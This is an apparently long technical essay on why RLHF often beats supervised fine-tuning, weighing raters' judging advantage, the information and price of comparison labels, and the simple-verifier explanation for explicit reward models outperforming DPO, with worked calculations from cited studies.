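
As long as the policy in RLHF writes worse than its raters, they can improve it by choosing between its outputs better than chance, even if they have no special talent for judging. Whether they judge better than they write begins to matter only when the policy reaches their level. Judging then becomes difficult, because they must notice small differences in work they could not have produced. Saunders and colleagues found that people often miss flaws even in short summaries. Labelers found about 50% more flaws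 when a model suggested critiques.

Whether judging is easier than writing also depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues mention hash functions, which turn any text into a short code. Checking a code may be no easier than computing it, because the obvious way to check is to compute it again. Finding a text that produces a given code is practically impossible if the hash function is good, but a program can check a proposed text in a moment. Most writing falls somewhere between these two cases. A reader can quickly see that a poem doesn't rhyme, but has to have read a novel to judge a summary of it.

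### What the model has to sample first

Raters can only choose among responses that the model produces. Touvron and colleagues have some evidence that these include good ones. After SFT on 27,540 annotations, they compared 180 human-written examples with the model's own samples and were surprised to find that the samples were often as good. They then shifted more of their annotation effort to comparisons. But the finding shows only that the model could match its annotators, not surpass them, and it reached that level through SFT alone.

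They also drew up to 100 samples per prompt and scored them with a reward model. As the number of samples grew, the median score stayed the same while the highest score kept rising. The gap between the two is how much the policy could gain by learning to write its best response every time. However, the reward model may have scored some of the top responses too highly.

Rare responses are hard to find by sampling. A response with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 6% chance. The KL penalty also makes rare responses harder to promote. Under the formula that DPO starts from, a response with an initial probability of 1 in a million must score $13.8\beta$ higher than the others, assuming they all score the same, before the policy gives it half the time. Training can also raise the probability of a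 response it never sampled by rewarding similar ones, but this gives developers little control over the result.

Sharma and colleagues simulated a perfect judge ranking poor samples. Each policy in the simulation chooses among 100 actions. A teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality, and a student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of its own actions, ranked by the true reward function. The copy that learns from rankings improves on the original student but ends up well below the imitator, because it hardly ever tried the best actions and so the rankings contained almost nothing about them.

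The third premise can be relaxed, though. Lambert points out that the preferred response in a comparison only has to be better than the other one, and that a model can learn from pairs in which both are wrong. A policy can therefore improve in stages. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of their chat model and collected new comparisons along the way, so that responses that were rare in one version could become common in a later one. Each stage still depends on what the previous version could write.

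The argument also depends on the reward model having learned the raters' preferences well, and this premise could fail. When annotators had rated one response significantly more helpful than the other, the helpfulness reward model of Touvron and colleagues agreed with their choice 80.7% of the time. When they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure, it agreed 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is enough to filter out bad responses. It is less useful for a policy that already writes well, because its samples probably differ less from one another, which makes the reward a less reliable guide to which is best.

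### People and networks

The judging advantage is the claim that people supply better information when they judge outputs than when they write them. It is easy to confuse with the simple-verifier hypothesis, which also says that judging is easier than doing but is about how easily networks learn to score outputs, whatever the source of the data.

The claim that raters judge better than they write and the simple-verifier hypothesis can each hold without the other. In the 3-SAT task of Saunders and colleagues, one program wrote the demonstrations and another checked the answers, and neither made mistakes, so judging was no more accurate than demonstrating. The simple-verifier hypothesis may still hold there, because a network can check an answer by going through the conditions one at a time, but has to search through combinations of values to find an answer.

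When the task is to reverse a hash function, raters' advantage in judging over writing is as large as it can be, because a rater with the right program can recognise a correct answer but could never write one. Yet hash functions scramble their input by design, so a network that sees only texts, hash codes and verdicts has almost no chance of learning the scoring rule. Scoring would be no easier for it to learn than answering.

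Two experiments could separate the advantage of judging better than writing from any benefit of a simple scoring rule. Developers could replace their annotators with people who write as well as they judge, which would remove only the judging advantage. Or people could score every sample themselves, without a reward model, which would remove only the benefit of the scoring rule.

### An experiment with the same people in both roles

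To measure the judging advantage, an experiment would have the same people spend equal time writing and judging, with prompts assigned to the two tasks at random so that neither gets systematically easier ones. The training would also have to match, and the simplest way to ensure that is to use SFT in both cases and vary only how the training text is produced.

| Group | What people do | What the model trains on |
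|---|---|---|
| Writing | Write a response to each prompt | Their responses |
| Judging | Choose the best of several model responses | The chosen responses |
| Control | Nothing | Model responses picked at random |

The gap between the judging group and the control group measures the value of people's choices, and the gap between the judging and writing groups shows which is the better use of their time. Choosing may take less time than writing, so the judging group could also win by producing more examples. A second comparison, with equal numbers of examples, would separate the effect of judging from the effect of having more examples. The candidate responses should come from a different model than the one being trained, because otherwise the judging group would also benefit from training on text that already resembles the model's own.

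A blind test would check the second and third premises. Each person would compare model responses with those of an equally skilled colleague, so that nobody recognises her own work. If people almost never prefer the model's response, they rarely see anything better than they could write themselves, and any gain from judging must have another source. New raters should grade the final models, with a control for length. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the writing group levels off first, as the argument predicts.

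Wu and colleagues came close to this design in one part of their project. The same trained labelers wrote summaries of book passages and compared summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model. SFT on 10,000 demonstrations did about as well as RLHF on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. With twice as much data for each method, RLHF was clearly better. Its lead was even larger when measured by the labelers' working time, because a comparison took them about a third as long as a demonstration.

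One would expect this pattern if demonstrations are limited by the people who write them. But any second kind of data may look useful once the first has stopped helping, and only the RLHF model was trained with a reward model and on its own samples. Wu and colleagues also chose a separate sampling temperature for each model, 0.6 for the SFT model and zero for the RLHF model.

Their results on whole books fit the argument less well. The largest RLHF models clearly beat the largest SFT model, but on average their summaries were still much worse than those written by people who had read the books. RLHF can evidently outperform SFT while the model still writes much worse than people do, so a win for RLHF is poor evidence that raters judge better than they write. The results don't rule out that explanation, though, because the models were trained on shorter pieces, where they may have been closer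 to the labelers' level.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote criticisms of 100 summaries of Reddit posts by InstructGPT, had the model revise each summary in 20 ways, and kept the revision closest in meaning to the criticism. They then used SFT to train one GPT-3 model on these revisions and another on the original summaries. Evaluators preferred the first model's summaries to the second's 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, and rated them about equal to those written by Reddit users. The criticism probably improved the training text, but no group spent the same time writing summaries for comparison. The criticisms also often described what a better summary would contain, so they were partly a form of writing.

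Sharma and colleagues used the same language model, rather than a person, as both writer and judge. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, DPO added little or nothing to SFT on GPT-4's answers. The same happened with Claude. But each comparison was between an answer by the stronger model and one by the weaker model in training. GPT-4 probably chose its own answer most of the time, and if so, the comparisons added little to its demonstrations. The result therefore may not show that the judging advantage disappears when writer and judge are equally capable.

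Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to people. A contractor who writes hundreds of answers may have too little incentive or knowledge to make each one detailed, but still prefer a detailed answer when she sees one. Part of the judging advantage would then come from effort instead of ability, and better pay or more time for writing would reduce it. Running the same experiment at two rates of pay would show how large that part is.

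## The volume and price of comparisons

Choosing between two responses is usually less work than writing one, as it was for Wu and colleagues' labelers, so developers might collect comparisons even if people wrote as well as they judge. On this explanation, RLHF outperforms SFT because the same money buys more human input.

"Human input" could mean the number of labels a budget buys, the information in each label, or the number of responses the policy trains on for each label. SFT trains on one response per demonstration, and DPO trains on two per comparison. Once fitted, a reward model can score as many new samples as the developer has the budget to generate.

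Comparison labels far outnumber demonstrations. InstructGPT had 33,000 prompts with rankings and 13,000 with demonstrations. For Llama 2's chat model, Touvron and colleagues added 1,418,091 comparisons to their 27,540 demonstrations, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration. They chose comparisons partly because of their price, but also because the SFT model already wrote so well.

### How much information a label carries

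A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose between pairs of its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports 900 bits of feedback, while DeepMind (2017) reports around 900 pieces of feedback, so the OpenAI figure in effect counts each choice as a full bit.

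Real choices carry less than one bit of information because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each picked the better response about 84% of the time. One choice then carries about 0.36 bits of information about which response is better.

Asking annotators for more than a choice between two responses raises the limit on how much information each answer can carry. A ranking of nine responses has 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most 18.5 bits. Touvron and colleagues' annotators chose between two responses and also rated how much better their choice was on a four-level scale, which gives eight possible answers, or at most 3 bits.

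A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. A rough calculation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts GPT-4's storage at about 3 bits per token of training text. InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers averaging 38 tokens to their own prompts, or about 114 bits each at that rate. The demonstrations total about 1.7 million bits, and the rankings at most 0.6 million, even if labelers had ranked nine responses every time. The demonstrations therefore contained more information than the rankings, unless the 3-bit estimate is nearly three times too high.

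The volume explanation therefore holds only if the bits in a comparison are more useful than those in a demonstration. They may well be, because a comparison's information is entirely about which response is better, while much of a demonstration's is about wording.

The success of reinforcement learning looks odd by the same arithmetic, since a response of hundreds of thousands of tokens may receive only a single label of success or failure. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls this puzzling.

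A reward model's scores depend on the human labels and on what the network learned in pretraining, so scoring another thousand samples gives the policy more training but no new evidence about what people prefer. Whether a reward model gets more out of the same labels than a policy would is a separate question.

### What a fixed budget buys

Companies rarely publish what they pay for labels. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found published prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison. They put the ratio of demonstration price to comparison price between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so a comparison may cost more than a demonstration. Any such ratio is rough because the two prices come from different projects. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the labels, they paid $0.0023 per demonstration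 and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1.

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and a comparison costs $1. The table shows what the money buys at three prices for a demonstration.

| Price ratio | Everything spent on demonstrations | A quarter spent on demonstrations, the rest on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 10,000 demonstrations | 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons |
| 2:1 | 5,000 demonstrations | 1,250 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons |
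| 10:1 | 1,000 demonstrations | 250 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons |

At a price ratio of 1:1, both plans provide 10,000 labels, so if the mixed plan produces a better model, the price of comparisons cannot be the reason. At 2:1, the developer gives up 3,750 demonstrations to get 7,500 comparisons, and at 10:1 only 750. By the estimate above, those 750 demonstrations, at 38 tokens each, still contain about 85,000 bits, while the 7,500 comparisons contain at most 7,500.

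Raghavendra and colleagues ran their main experiments at 1:1. They fixed the total number of examples at budgets from 100 to 20,000 and gave SFT all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO after SFT. They repeated this in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with four tasks:

- **Summarising Reddit posts**, scored by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.
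- **Giving helpful answers**, scored in the same way against reference answers.
- **Following precise instructions**, scored on the IFEval test.
- **Solving grade-school mathematics problems**, scored by accuracy on GSM8K.

Within each task, people produced both kinds of data or language models produced both.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best split shifted toward comparisons, and above 10,000 examples, a mix that put most of the budget into comparisons did better than SFT alone. Three comparisons per demonstration often worked well. In mathematics, however, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

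Every example counted as one unit of budget, so these gains do not come from comparisons being cheaper. They also do not come simply from having more comparisons. On three of the tasks (all except instruction following), 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT, even though the larger set had more demonstrations (15,000 instead of 1,250) and more comparisons (5,000 instead of 3,750).

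Comparisons could not replace demonstrations entirely. DPO without SFT did little for the smaller models, and in mathematics it did little even for the larger ones. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. In one problem, the task is to find the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, one at $33 and the other at twice that. After DPO alone on 10,000 comparisons, the model produced numbered steps but repeated the same line without reaching an answer. After SFT alone on 1,000 demonstrations, it used the right format but subtracted the $5 and answered $94. With 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 comparisons, it gave the correct answer, $104. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model how to lay out a solution, which was hard to learn through DPO on its own short answers.

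Raghavendra and colleagues then simulated other price ratios for mathematics and instruction following, from 10:1 to 1:5. SFT alone was the better use of money only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. Comparisons can therefore be worth buying even when they aren't cheap, though a low price strengthens the case for them.

These results cover models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and an offline method, so they do not measure what a reward model can do with unlimited samples. A comparison in DPO also includes two complete responses along with the annotator's one bit, so the model may learn partly by imitating the preferred response. SFT on the preferred responses alone would show how much of the gain comes from that text.

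A statistical result from outside language-model training gives a more general condition for buying comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a researcher who wants to estimate some quantity, such as how hedged wording relates to politeness. Two AI models guess the politeness score of each text. The researcher can pay a person either to give the true score or to say which guess is closer. If a true score costs $\rho$ times as much as a comparison, and the labels are bought without regard to the features of each text, the best plan includes some comparisons whenever

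$$\rho > \frac{\text{information gained from a true score}}{\text{information gained from a comparison}}.$$

If a true score is five times as informative as a comparison, comparisons are worth buying once a true score costs more than five times as much. Dong and colleagues also prove that when true scores contain information that comparisons lack, the estimate becomes unreliable as the share of true scores approaches zero. This resembles the failure of DPO without SFT, although their theorem is about estimating a quantity, not training a policy.

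### More comparisons or better ones

Adding comparisons does not always improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of volume with pairs from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small, carefully filtered training set did not produce a better reward model.

The score kept rising as Liu and colleagues added more filtered pairs. To filter them, people first checked labels under a detailed protocol. Language models then labelled similar pairs using those human decisions as examples, and reward models picked out labels in the remaining data that looked wrong. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on just 290,000 pairs (1.8% of an early version of the dataset), beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Even the pairs that were filtered out improved the model once Liu and colleagues swapped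 the preferred and rejected responses, so many of those pairs had probably been labelled backwards.

Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the human work made a large difference to the reward model's average benchmark score, which started at 71.0. They had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions and measured how the score changed.

| What annotators had | Gain in score |
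|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools, under the full protocol | 3.2 |

In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1. The most useful comparisons therefore took the most work, since annotators had to look up facts and have code run. This extra work narrows the price advantage that the volume explanation depends on.

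The 12 million unfiltered pairs are a weak test of whether more human labels help, however, because Liu and colleagues had reserved all the human-labeled pairs for the earlier stage. Their result shows that adding a large number of poor machine labels helps little. Touvron and colleagues had people label over a million comparisons under one set of guidelines, and their reward models were still becoming more accurate as the last batches arrived, so volume does help when the labels are good. Quality seems to matter for demonstrations too. Touvron and colleagues got notably better results after setting aside millions of examples from other sources in favor of a few thousand careful ones of their own.

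### One solution or twenty-three

SFT can also have too few demonstrations for the task. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the number of demonstrations used for SFT. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy further on mathematics problems. The dataset has an average of 23 correct solutions per problem. One version of SFT used one randomly chosen solution per problem, and another used all of them. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used no demonstrations, only whether the model's final answer was correct.

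On grade-school problems, the results depended on the number of solutions and on how many attempts the model had at each test problem.

| SFT trained on | One attempt | At least one success in 8 or 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One solution per problem | RL substantially better | About equal |
| About 23 solutions per problem | About equal | SFT better |

Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving. SFT levelled off after about five passes over the data, so repeating a single solution could not make up for the missing ones. For some of the earliest copies, reinforcement learning failed with certain random seeds, and Bansal and colleagues reported the successful runs. The pattern also holds for later copies, where this problem disappeared, so the comparison in the table does not depend on the early ones.

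Much of the advantage of reinforcement learning in this experiment thus comes from a shortage of demonstrations. Hou and colleagues found something similar when they gave SFT as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced. SFT on a single solution per problem trains the model on only one way to reach the answer. GRPO sampled 32 attempts at each problem on each of ten passes and could reinforce any that succeeded. Beyond some point, more attempts added little. In a separate experiment, 5 attempts per problem led to about the same final accuracy as 64.

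This result involved no human comparisons, so it cannot show that their low price explains RLHF's lead. It supports the narrower claim that SFT falls behind when varied, correct examples are too expensive to collect. At $0.50 to $1.00 each, 23 human solutions would cost $11.50 to $23 per problem, and full mathematical solutions probably cost more. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, 23 solutions would cost about five cents. The shortage is therefore most serious where people have to write the solutions or where no available model can solve the problems.

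Reinforcement learning can also run short of correct solutions, because the policy has to find them itself. On harder competition problems, Bansal and colleagues found it less effective relative to SFT, even with a model four times as large. It matched SFT on one solution per problem only after they added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original model's pretraining.

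## Reward models that learn more than policies from the same data

Training a policy on a reward model's scores usually works better than fitting it to the same comparisons with DPO. Neither the price of comparisons nor raters' skill at judging explains this advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find it puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because everything the reward model learns about the raters comes from those comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing a dataset can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Scoring new samples with the reward model does not add any either.

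### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues distinguish between global and local reward models. A global reward model is the ordinary kind used in RLHF. A local one uses a policy to do the scoring, by adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

DPO in effect fits a local reward model, measured relative to the reference policy.

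Theorem 2.2 in their paper compares fitting a policy directly with fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. It assumes that global and local reward models can express the same scoring functions, that every optimisation finds the true optimum, and that a bonus for randomness (entropy) replaces the KL penalty. Under these assumptions, the two procedures produce the same policy, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover.

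Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and raters prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons. The reward model fits best when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.8$, so A scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than B. Reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so A is four times as likely as B, with a probability of 80%. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons gives $\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B) = \ln 4$, so A again gets 80%. In the general proof, both fits likewise minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same scores. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy closest to the distribution those scores imply, which the directly fitted policy already matches.

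Theorem 2.3 includes the reference policy again and shows that RLHF and DPO agree if the network can represent the best possible policies. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 20% and $\beta = 1$, both methods multiply A's odds by 4, from 1 to 4 to even odds, which raises its probability to 50%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this equivalence holds only if the reference policy is good enough. They require that

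$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

for every comparison. In the example, the condition fails if the reference policy gives A 20% or less. At 10%, A ends up with 31%, and the trained policy still favours the response that most raters rejected. But RLHF and DPO both arrive at 31%, and Yang and colleagues accept that the optimal RLHF policy can also prefer the wrong response. Their condition therefore tells us when the shared answer agrees with the raters, not when the two methods agree with each other. They also show that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy moves away from a bad reference, so in practice training may stop short of the optimum.

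### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions. They used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, and open Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the global reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 comparisons.

Both offline and online training used DPO, so a difference between algorithms could not explain the result. Offline, DPO trained the policy on the human comparisons. Online, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The settings and number of training steps were the same, and GPT-4o judged the final summaries of 600 posts.

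Online DPO's win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points above that of offline DPO as Swamy and colleagues varied how many of the human comparisons they used. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second offline pass over the comparisons did. The improvement also appeared in the value of the training objective, which does not depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

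This is a mild form of online training, because all the samples came from the policy before its first update.

### Five other explanations

Before proposing their own explanation, Swamy and colleagues examined five others.

| Possible source of the online advantage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves | A reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they contain no new information about the raters |
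| Offline methods fail to stay close to the reference policy | Both methods used the same regulariser, and in earlier work a KL penalty on fresh samples did not fully close the gap |
| Additional samples make optimisation easier | Adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons were between samples from the SFT model |
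| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues claim only that none of these explanations accounts for the whole gap. The evidence against the first explanation, the one that *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* favours, is purely an argument about information. Samples can help a policy learn without adding information about the raters, just as a worked example can help a student who already has the textbook. The test with extra prompts is also limited, because more posts would not improve the policy if 25 summaries for each original post already gave it all the help that samples can give.

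The test of varied data supports Swamy and colleagues' conclusion less well than they suggest. They sampled pairs of summaries from the SFT model, had GPT-4o choose the better one, and used these comparisons for all the preference training. Offline DPO then did about as well as an online round starting from the SFT model, so the usual online lead of 10 to 12 points disappeared. That would be expected if much of the lead came from training on the model's own samples, since the offline method now had them too. Swamy and colleagues find the result unsurprising because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of text. However, the labels now also came from a different source, GPT-4o, which graded the final summaries as well, and a reward model may help less when the labels are less noisy.

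Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, identify a different problem with how DPO stays close to the reference policy. They prove, under mild assumptions, that DPO cannot improve a policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. DPO can almost always reduce its loss by moving away from the reference policy, even when that policy is ideal. This could help explain why DPO trails other methods, but it cannot by itself explain the gap Swamy and colleagues measured, because they used DPO for online training as well.

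### Simple rules and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation, the simple-verifier hypothesis, has two premises. The first is that in many tasks, the rule for scoring a response is simpler than a policy that writes high-scoring responses. The second is that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If both hold, a reward model can learn the scoring rule from a set of comparisons too small for learning the policy directly, and reinforcement learning can then use that rule to find the policy.

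They illustrate this with a maze. Suppose a robot has a map of a maze with 100 squares and must learn from examples which square is the goal. There are 100 possibilities, so about 7 bits are enough. If it instead learns a direction for each square, it has to choose among $4^{100}$ policies, which takes 200 bits. Very few of those policies take the shortest route to a single goal, and a robot that learns the goal first and then plans only has to consider those few. A language model always has the equivalent of a map, because each token it writes is simply added to the text.

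Theorem 3.1 states this idea for RLHF. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward functions and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the set of policies that are optimal for one of them. Fitting a reward from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ and then running reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons with the search restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. This requires that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward, and that the reward implied by the directly fitted policy is simple. The theorem shows what RLHF gains if reward models are simple, but not that they are. Swamy and colleagues know of no other practical way to restrict the search.

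One might object that DPO turns every reward into a policy and every policy into a reward, so that neither should be harder to learn. Swamy and colleagues reply that a policy's token probabilities correspond to a value function, which measures how good the possible continuations are, and not just to the reward of a finished response. For a partial response $y_{\le t}$, the value function with an entropy bonus is

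$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ starting with } y_{\le t}} e^{r(x,y')}.$$

Suppose a two-word summary can start with "nervous" or "happy" and end with "date" or "trip", and the reward is 2 points for "nervous date" and 0 for anything else. The best policy writes "nervous" first 81% of the time, follows it with "date" 88% of the time, and chooses evenly between "date" and "trip" after "happy". The reward contains one fact, but the policy consists of three probabilities, the first of which depends on what can come later. A 50-token summary has an enormous number of possible beginnings, and the policy must give next-token probabilities for each. Policies and value functions are easy to convert into each other, but getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. DPO therefore has to learn the policy from the comparisons, while RLHF can learn the reward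 from them and then compute the policy.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that this can change how much data is needed. In their setting, responses have two tokens and the reward depends on only $k$ of the text's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than $d/n$. The gap arises because a value function mixes the reward with what the reference policy is likely to write next, so it depends on many more features. If 50 out of 1,000 features affect the reward, the two errors are roughly $345/n$ and $1000/n$, ignoring constants.

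But this result needs a reward model explicitly restricted to $k$ features, and it takes part of the correct answer as given. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, but they can only bound its error by $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. At the sample sizes where their limit on DPO applies, that guarantee is no better than DPO's.

Their experiments support the practical claim on a small scale. With GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model learned more than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer. This is the expected result if the explicit model's advantage comes from needing less data. The steady gap that Swamy and colleagues found is weaker evidence. Under their hypothesis, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, and they suggest that 93,000 comparisons are far too few to see it shrink.

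*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a related result for imitation. When demonstrators solve a task in different ways, an imitator's loss of reward shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ demonstrations, while the error of a model fitted to the rewards shrinks roughly as $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the imitator's guaranteed loss falls to a tenth and the reward model's error to a hundredth. This comparison is closer to RLHF versus SFT than to online versus offline training, but the reward model here learns from numerical rewards, which carry more information than a choice between two responses.

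### Testing the hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model to show that scoring summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This evidence is indirect because a network's size only limits how complex a function it can represent, and the function it learned may be simpler. The policy also sampled the summaries at a low temperature (0.1), so they may have been too similar for a better reward model to make much difference.

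The reward model's size matters more in mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used language models as judges to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Training the judge beforehand improved the policy when the judge had 32 billion parameters, but not when it was as small as the policy. Judging mathematical answers may be harder than judging Reddit summaries, in which case the hypothesis predicts a smaller benefit from a separate reward model.

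If the hypothesis is right, online training should also lose its advantage when scoring a response is no simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first experiment used two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and chose the better summary in each. An online round after offline DPO now raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. This agrees with the hypothesis, because the policy has few later tokens to plan for. But shortening the output also removes most of the other difficulties that online training might help with. A model that writes two words has little chance to compound its own mistakes (exposure bias), and it is fairly easy to tell which word deserves the credit. Many of the 25 samples were probably also identical at a temperature of 0.1, which would leave the reward model with little to rank.

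In the other test, they kept the normal length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. A program that computes this score for any post has to store the post's reference summary, and it could write the best response by copying that summary. Scoring is therefore as complicated as writing, and online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

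The reward model's input does not include the reference summary, so for a new post it can learn to predict what references usually look like, but not which words this writer chose. Online training should fail with such a reward under any explanation, because the policy cannot learn from an uninformative reward. The test would be more convincing if it compared two rules that reward models learn equally accurately from the same data, one that is easy to turn into a policy and one that requires planning. Both tasks should use summaries of the same length.

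*The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that the models verified facts better than they produced them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. Earlier researchers found no such gap with Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training's advantage on factual questions should appear and disappear with the gap.

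*Aletheia* (2026) found an advantage for online training that a learned reward model cannot explain. It trained language models to judge code using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which do not require a learned reward model, and tested how well they picked the best of several programs. GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.27 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 6.65 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. Some other difference between the methods must be responsible, and a similar difference may contribute to the gap in summarisation.

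### Explicit and implicit reward models

DPO also produces scores, so researchers can test its policy as a reward model against an ordinary one. They call DPO's scores implicit rewards and the scores from a separate output layer explicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to new kinds of data compared with an explicit reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On test data from the same source as the training data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so neither had an advantage. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across five kinds of change in the data, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower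 on average and 7% lower at worst.

The explicit reward model's better scores also produced a better policy. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO model with a length-controlled win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds of DPO on fresh samples raised the win rate to 13.86% when an explicit reward model ranked the samples and to 11.13% when DPO's implicit reward ranked them. Both versions trained on their own samples, so the source of the scores accounts for the difference.

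These results show that explicit reward models often learn more than policies from the same comparisons, but they don't establish that this is because scoring is a simpler task. Swamy and colleagues found the explicit model more accurate even on familiar data, and they attribute this to policies being harder to learn. Lin and colleagues, however, found no difference on familiar data, which the simple-verifier hypothesis does not obviously explain.

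Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge the explanation more directly. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. The implicit reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though the implicit model never produced a correct route itself. If it had to learn to write correct answers before it could recognise them, it should have done badly.

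This is possible because an implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how large the probability is. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can be at least $\delta$ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$, the policy could rank every correct response above every incorrect one while its chance of writing a correct answer rose only from one in a billion to less than three in a billion.

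Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their sensitivity to wording. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, while an implicit model scores particular tokens. Training an implicit model to raise the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another, since the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. To test this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

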